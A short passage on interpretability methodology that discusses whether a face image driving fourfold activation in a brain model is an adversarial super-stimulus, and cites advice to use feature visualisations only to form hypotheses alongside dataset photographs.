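Bladon and Bent suggest that their face picture, with its fourfold activation, is an adversarial "super-stimulus" and not a typical example of what the brain model responds to. Recording the preprocessing correctly would let another researcher reproduce that activation, but it couldn't show whether the picture is adversarial or typical. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always showing photographs from the dataset as well.
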